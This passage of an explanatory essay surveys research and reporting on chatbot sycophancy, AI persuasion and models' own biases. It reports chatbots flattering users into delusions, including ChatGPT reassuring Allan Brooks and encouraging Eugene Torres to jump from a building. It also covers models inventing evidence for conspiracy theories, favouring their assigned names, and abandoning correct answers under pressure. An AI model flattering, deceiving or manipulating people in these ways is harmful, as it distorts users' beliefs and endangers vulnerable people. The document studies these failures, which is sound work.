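Here S is how many times more likely the conversation so far would be if vaccines were dangerous than if they were safe, and α is 1/99. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) explains that companies comparing two versions of a product can use the same inequality to check their results after every customer without increasing the risk of a false alarm. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves a version of the inequality for hypotheses that average over an unknown quantity, such as the rate of sycophancy in the user's hypotheses.

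This limit fits the simulations. The naive user became falsely certain half the time when the bot was completely sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues say that the risk remaining after their remedies was, in some cases, slightly higher than the risk from an impartial bot. With 10,000 conversations at each level, even an increase of a few tenths of a percentage point can be statistically significant. They are right that this could still matter, because if one in a thousand of a billion users had a conversation that went wrong, a million people would be affected. But a reasoner who was never wrong when 99% confident would be underconfident, so an error rate of about 1% is not a defect in the informed user's reasoning.

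However, the limit is an average, so the rate for particular bots can be much higher. If all her mistakes involved bots in one tenth of the range she considers possible, as many as 10% of her conversations with those bots could end in false certainty. If she had initially thought there was only a one in 50 chance that the bot was highly sycophantic, the limit for such bots would be about 50%. The naive user gives that possibility no weight at all, so no limit applies to her.

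Her starting opinion about vaccines matters too. If she were already 80% confident that they were dangerous, the limit would rise to about 4%. So a wish would have some influence even on a perfect reasoner if it had affected her starting opinion.

People sometimes defend Bayesian reasoning by arguing that mistakes in one's starting opinion will stop mattering as evidence accumulates. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) describes the familiar form of this defence, which is that, under various conditions, a reasoner who keeps getting evidence will become certain of the truth with probability 1. The informed user may never benefit from this if the bot is completely sycophantic and can say anything. She avoids the illusion, but she would learn nothing about vaccines even from a million replies, because they depend only on what she has said.

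Someone who has been warned that chatbots flatter people still knows much less than the perfect reasoner does. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two users who developed delusions while talking to chatbots, both came to suspect flattery but kept spiralling. Suspicion protects a user only if they can work out how much to discount each reply, and a real person has to guess how often the bot flatters and how it chooses what to say.

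### Evidence that comes from one's own guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why agreement can feel like learning. In its model, a bot generates the examples one would expect to see if the user's guess were right, instead of taking examples from the world.

Suppose the businesswoman is 60% confident that companies like hers usually recover. She asks a chatbot, which tells her about one such company. A fairly chosen example has a 60% chance of being a success if such companies usually recover, and a 40% chance if they usually fail. But this bot bases its choice on what she says. 60% of the time, she says that such companies recover, and the bot then gives her a success with a 60% chance. When she says that they fail, it gives her a success with a 40% chance.

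She hears about a success 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and becomes 69% confident that companies like hers recover. The other 48% of the time she hears about a failure, and her confidence drops to 50%. Her average confidence after the conversation is still 60%. These figures would be the same even if every company like hers had failed.

Batista and Griffiths show that this is true in general. Let d₀ be what the user already knows, and let p(h | d₀) be her confidence in a hypothesis h. She states a hypothesis h*, which she draws from her beliefs, and the bot then produces an example d₁ from h*. The derivation has three steps:

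1. The chance of getting a particular example is the sum, over every hypothesis she might state, of p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀).
2. After seeing the example, her confidence in h is p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀), divided by the probability she had given to that example. That probability is the same sum as in the first step.
3. To find her average confidence, multiply her confidence after each example by the chance of getting that example, and add up the results. The two sums cancel, leaving the total of p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) over all examples. The probabilities of the examples add up to 1, so this total is p(h | d₀), which is her original confidence.

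The judge's average belief did not change either, but her evidence was still informative. Her average confidence in guilt rose from 30% to 50% when the defendant was guilty and fell to about 21% when he was innocent. The businesswoman's average stayed at 60% whichever answer was true.

Although the average stays the same, each individual can become very confident. If the businesswoman keeps stating the same hypothesis, she keeps getting examples drawn from it and grows more and more certain that it is true. If she sometimes changes her mind, the examples still follow her expectations. It is as if someone picked one hypothesis at random, using her original probabilities, and then showed her a world in which it was true. After enough conversation, she has a 60% chance of becoming nearly certain that companies like hers recover and a 40% chance of becoming nearly certain that they fail.

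Like the naive user, she is mistaken about where the examples come from. Once she has stated her guess, the bot is as likely to produce a given example whether the guess is true or false. If she knew this, she would ignore the example and stay at 60%.

### The experiment with even numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested their account with a version of a well-known puzzle. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed sets such as 8-10-12, which fitted. The rule was only that the numbers had to increase. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 eventually found the rule.

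Psychologists often use Wason's puzzle to illustrate confirmation bias, but proposing sets that fit a person's guess can be a sensible strategy. If the real rule is narrower than the guess, some of those sets will break it, and the person will discover the mistake. The strategy fails in this puzzle because the real rule is broader than the guess, so every set that fits the guess also fits the rule.

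In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers had to be even, and the chatbot GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the examples. Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online. Each person saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right, then did the same after each of two more examples. One group saw even numbers from a random list. For two other groups, the experimenters told the chatbot to choose examples that fitted the rule and either confirmed each person's guess (one group) or contradicted it (the other). A fourth group used the default chatbot, which had no instructions about how to choose examples.

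| Examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradicting the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison, but the difference is large, at almost 24 percentage points (plus or minus about 10). They had planned to compare examples that confirmed people's guesses with examples that contradicted them. The rule was found by 8.4% of people who saw confirming examples and 14.1% of those who saw contradicting ones. This difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant. They had also planned to compare the default chatbot with the contradicting examples, and that difference was significant,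 though only on a one-sided test.

The weak result for contradicting examples is a little surprising, since they ought to show people that their guesses are wrong. Possibly this is because an example can rule out one guess and suggest another that is just as narrow. Someone who has guessed "increases by two" might see 2-8-14 and conclude that the numbers have to be evenly spaced. A random list is more likely to include sets that go down or have uneven gaps, and to rule out several wrong guesses at once.

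More people dropped out when the examples were random. About 16% of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of those whose guesses the bot confirmed. The people who dropped out may have been the ones doing badly, but even if all of them had failed to find the rule, about 25% of the whole group would still have found it, far more than with the default chatbot.

Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Their evidence is weaker for success at finding the rule, because they counted two groups as equivalent if their success rates differed by less than about 12 points. With rates of only 6% and 8%, one bot could still be much more harmful than the other. The results for confidence are clearer. Both bots made people more confident, although more than nine in ten of their users had not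 found the rule.

Praise does not seem to have been the main problem. In a fifth group, the chatbot enthusiastically praised people's thinking but had no instructions about which examples to choose, and 11.8% of the group found the rule. That is twice the rate for the default chatbot, though the numbers are too small to show that praise helped.

The puzzle took most people about five minutes, and they had no reason to care about the answer, so the results may not carry over to beliefs about a marriage or a business. The experiment does show that well-chosen examples can keep people from the truth even when none of the examples is false. Every set of numbers the bot chose to confirm a guess was also supposed to fit the real rule. Someone who had just guessed "even numbers going up by two" and then saw 8-10-12 couldn't tell from the numbers whether the bot had picked them at random or because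 of her guess.

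## Flattery and persuasion: what AI systems do to human belief

People also ask chatbots about their marriages, their health and their big ideas, sometimes for weeks. A chatbot can affect their beliefs through flattery, which confirms what they already think, or through persuasion, which moves them toward a claim that someone else has chosen. For example, a chatbot flatters the businesswoman when it agrees with her that her company is recovering, and a bank's chatbot persuades her when it talks her into a loan she did not want. Flattery may be harder to notice because it leaves her opinion the same and only makes her more certain of it.

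### Two men who asked for the truth

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Within three weeks he believed he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the codes protecting the internet. The New York Times analysed the transcript in a report that DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Brooks had written 90,000 words, and ChatGPT had produced more than a million.

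Brooks had doubts throughout. He knew that he had not finished high school, and he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real. It reassured him every time. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, and later told it that it had become a "hype man". Its cheerful admission comforted him for a while.

Fifty reassurances from the same chatbot gave Brooks little more evidence than one, just as repeated self-checks add little when they always miss the same mistakes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than 200 messages from one of the conversations. Milton reports that the chatbot agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of them and flattered him for being unique in 91%.

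Brooks also asked other people. Four old friends were enthusiastic, but they were judging from screenshots of the same conversation. His brother told him to snap out of it, and ChatGPT then wrote a long explanation of why Brooks did not have delusions of grandeur. When the experts he contacted did not reply, ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious. Sid, in Mele's example, explained away Roz's refusals in much the same way.

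Michigan Public (2026) reports that Brooks became less certain when nobody responded. He described his work to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. The New York Times says Gemini gave this answer because it came to the story fresh. When the paper's reporters gave Gemini and another chatbot, Claude, excerpts from the middle of his conversation with ChatGPT, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. But Milton reports that Brooks had already consulted Gemini a week or so earlier and had got the answer that he would be a genius if his theory worked. He later realised that his first question had been leading and that he had asked the second more neutrally. So using a fresh chatbot was not enough, and how he asked seems to have mattered too.

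Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about the idea that the world is a computer simulation, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). He came to believe he could escape the simulation. Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'* reports that ChatGPT encouraged him to jump from a 19-storey building to prove he could bend reality, and that he finally told it to stop "gassing me up" and tell him the truth.

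ChatGPT then told Torres that it had lied to him and manipulated him, and that it had done the same to 12 other people, as eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* recounts. Torres came to believe that he had to protect the chatbot's "morality" rather than returning to his old view of the world.

A chatbot's confession that it has deceived its user is weaker evidence than a person's confession would be. People rarely admit to lying unless they have lied, but a system that tends to agree with its user will also agree that it has deceived him, and may invent the details. Brooks's chatbot apologised at length too, and told him that it had reported itself to human staff at OpenAI. Adler knew that it could not do this, and OpenAI confirmed it. Both men had correctly suspected flattery, but each put his suspicion to the chatbot that had been flattering him.

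### What is disputed about "AI psychosis"

Journalists and some clinicians have called cases like these "AI psychosis". Counting the people who come forward can't show how common such cases are. Milton reports that a support group Brooks helps to run had more than 200 members by January 2026, but some had joined because of a husband or another relative. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025. If one in 100,000 of them would have had a delusional episode that year anyway, that would be 7,000 people, many of whom would probably have talked to ChatGPT about it.

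It is also unclear how many of these people were already vulnerable. Neither Brooks nor Torres had a history of mental illness. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Another member of the support group, Tom Millar, already had post-traumatic stress disorder when ChatGPT called him a visionary physicist.

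The hardest question is whether a chatbot caused a person's delusions or fed existing ones. Gruber (2025) objects that the reporting on Torres gives plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed his delusions but none that it caused them. A manic person may talk to a chatbot all night because he is manic, but the lost sleep could then make his mania worse. Vasan thought that the chatbot had turned a small spark into a full-blown fire in Brooks's case, which would make it partly responsible even if the problem began with him.

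There is better evidence that chatbots fail to challenge delusions that users bring to them. Milton describes a 2025 study in which researchers gave several models a message from someone who believed he was dead and wondered why people treated him normally. Only 45% of the replies from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, said that the user was alive. By its own estimate, OpenAI has since reduced inappropriate responses to users in mental distress by 65% to 80%.

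### Flattery in ordinary advice

Most people who use chatbots do not become deluded, so experiments on ordinary users are a fairer test of what flattery does. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on every post had said that the writer was in the wrong, but the models, on average, said the writer was not in 51% of cases. This is weak evidence of flattery, because a model choosing between the two verdicts at random would have sided with the writer half the time. The paper also used about 3,000 general requests for advice, which provide better evidence. Human advisers endorsed what the person had done in 39% of these cases, and the models did so much more often.

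Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to see how flattery affects people. In one, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post and read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. On a seven-point scale, those who read the flattering response rated themselves about two points more in the right. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

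The experimenters compared flattery with criticism, not neutral advice. They told the other version of GPT-4o to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever it was. They also asked for ratings only after the conversation. The gap could therefore mean that flattery made people more self-righteous, that criticism made them less so, or both. Nobody knew who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some of the people who felt justified may have been right. But the experiment shows that a verdict given regardless of the facts can change how people judge their own conduct.

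People also trusted the flattering version more. In the live conversations, they rated it about 8% higher for competence and reliability and 9% higher for moral qualities such as honesty, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again. In their own words, people described the flattering and critical versions as "objective" or "fair" about equally often. Naive realism may explain this, because a user who assumes she sees her quarrel as it really is will think a chatbot that agrees with her does too.

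The chatbot's omissions may have helped. The flattering version was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or how things might look to them. A user who had already left out the other side of the story would have had little reason to notice that the chatbot had too.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues found that flattering chatbots made people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. Batista and Griffiths cite this work as evidence that flattery raises confidence. Cheng and colleagues point out that the problem could reinforce itself, because developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings.

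### How well AI persuades

Persuasion, unlike flattery, requires changing what the user thinks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, involving 6,923 people, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In three of them, people rated how far they agreed with a statement about British policy, from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, had weeks of notice and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further AI shifted it.

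| Persuaders | Shift toward the statement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it did not make them significantly more persuasive. The AI normally wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human length and speed.

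This is probably because a faster writer can make more claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that a claim did not have to be true to help. However, 13 groups is a small sample, and the groups differed in more than their number of claims. People also seemed unable to spot inaccurate claims, since their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

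In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The donation experiment also had no detectable effect four and a half months later, when people made a new decision about giving. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's outlook permanently, but Brooks and Torres returned to their conversations every day.

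A change of opinion about policy is not necessarily an illusion, since someone may change her mind about a tax because she has learned something true about it. To find out whether people resist falsehoods any better, researchers have to use the same method to argue for false claims.

### Whether persuasion favours the truth

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in earlier work that conversations with AI could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. This was encouraging because it suggested that people would listen to evidence against a belief they cared about. But it did not show whether people changed their minds because the evidence was true, or whether a fluent stream of apparent facts would have persuaded them of either side.

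In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the person rated it again. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

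| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first two rows show no advantage for the truth on average. OpenAI's normal safeguards made little difference, since standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. The newer models in the last three rows had explicit permission to invent evidence. About 41% of Claude's claims in support of the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's.

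GPT-5.2, which the researchers also tested, mostly ignored the instruction to mislead people into believing the theory and argued against it instead. People who talked to it became 14 points less convinced on average. A chatbot can therefore be hard to use for deception, but this depends on how its developer built it, not on how well its users judge evidence.

The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing against a theory also lowered the share of people who would post in support of it on social media by about 24 percentage points, while arguing for a theory raised that share by much less. People may come to half-believe a theory in private but hesitate to support it in public.

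An AI system can mislead people by choosing which true facts to present. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and the share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of these conversations it didn't argue for the theory, often because it started presenting facts and ended up arguing against it. But where it did argue for it, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect. It could mention suspicious-looking facts and leave out the context that explained them.

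People's opinions of the chatbots did not reliably reflect which one was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they thought the chatbot arguing for the theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information, and they rated it as no more biased than the one arguing against. But when Costello and colleagues combined the results of all four experiments, using only conversations in which the chatbot had followed its instructions, people had a slightly better opinion of the one arguing against. People evidently did not notice that they were being misled, though these results do not show that they prefer to be.

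### Why people do not become suspicious

People are not generally gullible. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues have argued that people monitor what they hear for reasons to doubt it, a process the researchers call epistemic vigilance. Listeners consider whether a speaker knows the subject, means well and has been right before, and they notice hesitation or an obvious interest in being believed. If nothing triggers doubt, they provisionally accept what they hear.

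Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that these cues do not apply to AI speakers. A person who talks fluently about a difficult subject has usually had to study it, but a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong. A person who listens patiently and tailors advice is giving up time, which is some evidence of goodwill, but a chatbot can do this for millions of people with almost no effort. It also earns no commission, so users don't see the motive that makes them wary of a salesman. Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals" because they are real but are not evidence of the knowledge or goodwill they would suggest in a person.

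Brooks had used ChatGPT for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and he told the New York Times that he "always felt like it was right". A good track record is a sensible reason to trust someone, but good recipes are little evidence that a chatbot can judge new mathematics. Torres had a similar track record to rely on, from using ChatGPT for spreadsheets.

Maynard offers this as a hypothesis, and the experiments support only part of it. Hackenburg's results suggest that people miss inaccurate claims in text conversations, but the number of claims also predicted how persuasive human speakers were. People may be bad at checking facts during a conversation, whoever is talking. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable. In Costello's experiments, more educated people and frequent AI users were slightly harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI were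 easier to persuade in either direction. Frequent users may have learned when to doubt AI, as people learned to doubt advertisements, or people who are harder to persuade may use AI more.

### Warnings and corrections

Telling people that they are talking to a fallible machine is the simplest remedy, but it does not seem to do much. For three weeks, every conversation Brooks had with ChatGPT carried a line at the bottom saying that it can make mistakes. Torres says that he once received a message urging him to get mental help, but that it quickly disappeared and ChatGPT explained it away, Tom's Hardware reports. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

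A general warning applies equally to everything a chatbot says, so it gives the user no reason to doubt one claim more than another. Knowing that a book contains a mistake somewhere has the same weakness. The warned user also doesn't learn how the chatbot chooses its replies, which the informed user in the simulations knew exactly.

Specific corrections work much better. After the conversations promoting a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is strong evidence that people can give up a false belief they have just acquired, though these people had held theirs for only a few minutes and the researchers who had deceived them admitted it.

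Outside an experiment, someone has to know which claims are false before correcting them. When GPT-4o had to argue truthfully, about 94% of its claims for the conspiracy theories passed the fact-check, so there were few false statements to correct. A useful correction would have had to supply the facts GPT-4o left out.

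## AI systems: whether they bend their beliefs

ChatGPT misled Allan Brooks with false statements that his mathematics was real. This doesn't show that ChatGPT believed them, because a system with no beliefs can still produce false statements. The first question is therefore whether AI systems have beliefs that they could bend.

### What it takes for a model to have a belief

Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if people can predict its behaviour well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into a test of nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They used 500 cases from each of three areas: medical records, social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. They asked the models 16 questions about each case. In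 the medical cases, for example, a model had to estimate the probability that a patient had chronic kidney disease and decide, under various assumptions about costs, whether to test the patient.

If the model has a belief about the patient, a single number, its confidence that he is ill, should predict all its answers. Smolin and Wilder inferred this number, z, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed that

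log odds of yes = α + β × log odds of z,

where α and β depend on the question, and β is positive so that more confidence always makes a yes more likely. For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions usually put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Some questions said that missing the disease was r times as bad as a needless test. An ideal reasoner would then order the test whenever the probability of disease was above 1/(r + 1), which is 33% if missing it is twice as bad and 5% if it is 19 times as bad. Josh's belief about his chocolate follows the same rule, but here the rule determines only the decision. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the ideal thresholds while a single z still predicted its answers, so the harm from each error seems to have affected its decisions and not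 its belief. However, it had no stake in the patient's health. Weaker models were less consistent, and often said yes only at a higher probability if the question described the same decision as a bet.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. A spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk would also give consistent answers. It is also unclear what would have the belief. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their probability estimates depended on which piece of reasoning they had just written. The same model may therefore believe one thing in one conversation and something else in another.

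### Whether self-deception needs a felt motive

If a language model feels nothing, no belief can comfort it, so it cannot have a comforting illusion, however biased it is. One could argue that it cannot deceive itself in other ways either. Beth looked at photographs of herself with her father because other memories hurt, and perhaps nothing hurts a language model. On this view, a model that leans toward pleasing answers is wrong in one direction, like a clock that runs fast, but it isn't deceiving itself.

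The opposite view is that a trained preference can bias beliefs just as a feeling can. Mele's conditions for self-deception require a biasing motive, but they do not require the motive to feel like anything. Josh's low threshold would mislead him even if he felt calm while reading about chocolate. Training on people's ratings could give a model a similarly low threshold for accepting answers that people like. Interpretationists would add that they identify desires, like beliefs, by how well attributing them predicts behaviour.

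Researchers could test a model's bias by changing which conclusion the model has a reason to favour. A fast clock is fast whatever the time, but people's mistakes in the electric-shock experiments changed when a different conclusion became welcome. If the model's mistakes changed in the same way, its bias would at least work like a motive. That would be some reason to speak of self-deception, but not to say that the model takes comfort in its beliefs.

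### A preference that follows a name

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war", and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured themselves in 87% to 98% of their answers. But GPT-4o showed no preference when the researchers used it through the programming interface (API), probably because the website gives the model a hidden instruction saying that it is ChatGPT and the API does not.

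Lehr and colleagues then told the models their names, sometimes falsely. The table shows how often each model's answers favoured its real name.

| Model and rival | Instructions gave its real name | Instructions gave the rival's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 90% | 12% |

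The preference reversed in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, Gemini's preference for itself over GPT disappeared. The models even favoured "Kingo", a model that Lehr and colleagues had made up, when told in their instructions that they were Kingo.

The name also affected judgments that could have practical consequences. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a medical chatbot's safety at 4.77 out of 7 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave ratings of 4.57 and 5.12. Across 24 such comparisons, which also covered job candidates and security software, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned name in 20. Most of the differences were small, but telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced them.

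This bias changes with the identity a model is given, as a motivated bias would. But a company's assistant usually speaks well of the company's products, so a model told "You are ChatGPT" might predict praise for ChatGPT without having any stake in it. Lehr and colleagues reply that the models also linked pleasant words with "me" when they had no assigned name. That makes role-playing a less likely explanation, but the models may have learned the link from people's writing, which probably also pairs "me" with pleasant words. The experiments show a bias that works like self-love in some ways, though Lehr and colleagues say the results do not imply sentience. They tested eight models from GPT-4o's generation, and newer ones may behave differently.

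### False statements and social pressure

Sycophancy is a more obvious candidate for a trained motive. To see how models respond when a user is wrong about them, Wu adapted the choice-blindness experiments for fifteen models. Each model read 200 pairs of AI-written answers, chose the better one in each pair and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to explain why. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time.

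When a model did accept a false statement about which answer it had preferred, its response could look very human. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 objected to 99 of 100 such statements. In the remaining case, it had called an answer "unhelpful and repetitive", but praised the same answer as focused and clear after being told it had preferred it.

The low rates are not good evidence of self-knowledge, because the models' choices and reasons were still in the conversation. People in the earlier experiments could not look back at theirs. Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had given only the letter of their choice. Without their reasons, four of the fifteen were significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although the letter contradicting the statement was still in the conversation. Six models detected nearly every false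 statement with or without their reasons, and one did better without them. Wu summarizes detection as shallow text matching, which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the six models that did well either way.

The models did much worse under pressure. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The thirteen models with usable results gave way at a median rate of 91.4%, although many had just shown that they could tell which answer they had chosen.

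Changing one's mind is sometimes reasonable. Many of the pairs were close, and people in Wu's study agreed with the existing ratings only 56% of the time. A judge who is 60% confident and meets an equally reliable judge who disagrees should become undecided. This could justify abandoning some choices when a user disagrees without giving reasons, but hardly nine in ten. The results also do not show whether the models' beliefs changed or only what they said. If a belief had changed, the model's answers to other questions about the same pair should have changed too, as in Smolin and Wilder's test. Wu tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but none from the GPT-5 family.

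Wu also found that developers could easily miss a fault in the preferences they train into a model. Many developers use a reward model, a system that learns from people's choices to score a language model's answers. Wu reversed some of the choices that two small reward models learned from. Reversing a fifth of them lowered one model's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, but shrank the gap between its scores for better and worse answers by more than half. When half the choices were reversed, so that they carried no information, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers was no better than picking at random. The winning scores still rose as the number of answers increased, because the highest of 64 scores is nearly always higher than a single score, even if the scores mean nothing. A developer who watched only the scores would therefore think that the answers were improving.

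### Challenges to factual claims

Models may resist pressure better when the facts are clear. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) had four models rate their agreement with twelve health claims on a seven-point scale. Some claims were clearly false, some exaggerated a real effect, and some were broadly reasonable but too absolute. Each model then wrote a claim contradicting its own position. Qi and Lerman showed the model this claim, attributing it to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and to evidence ranging from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial.

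They measured how easily a model moved by dividing its shift by the strength of the challenge. To get that strength, they scored the source and the evidence from 1 to 4 each and multiplied the two scores. A one-point shift therefore counts as 1 after the weakest challenge and 1/16 after the strongest. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Clearly false claims | Exaggerated claims | Absolute claims |
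|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Qi and Lerman conclude that the models were immune on clearly false claims. This fairly describes Qwen, but Llama moved almost as readily toward clearly false claims as on exaggerated ones. Movement on the other claims may have been an improvement, because someone who has endorsed an absolute statement often should back down a little. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that responds to good evidence from one that simply gives in.

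Qi and Lerman cite several earlier studies in which models often yielded to a user's objections, including work by Huang, Kwak and An on persuasive conversations. Most of those studies varied one feature of the persuasion at a time. Qi and Lerman varied the source and the evidence together, but they gave each model only one written challenge, while a user in a long conversation can make many.

### Holding on and giving way

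A model can also give too much weight to its own answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied both faults, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two latitudes for a city. It then read an answer supposedly from another language model, along with that model's accuracy, and chose again. In half of the conditions it could see its first answer. In the rest the researchers had hidden it, which would be impossible with people because they remember what they said.

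When the model could see its first answer and got no advice, it never changed that answer, and its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high. Seeing the answer gave it almost no new information. To check whether the model was merely copying, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong answer as its own. It changed that answer about three-quarters of the time, so it was evidently still processing the question.

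The model overreacted when the adviser disagreed. Suppose it is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 63%. When its first answer was hidden, the model's confidence moved on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to roughly 37%, and it would change its answer. When the adviser agreed, the model's confidence moved by about the right amount.

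On a question with two possible answers, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than chance. Yet when the model was 77% confident and could not see its first answer, it switched about half the time after such an adviser disagreed. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice changed the model's answer 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39% of the time when it was visible.

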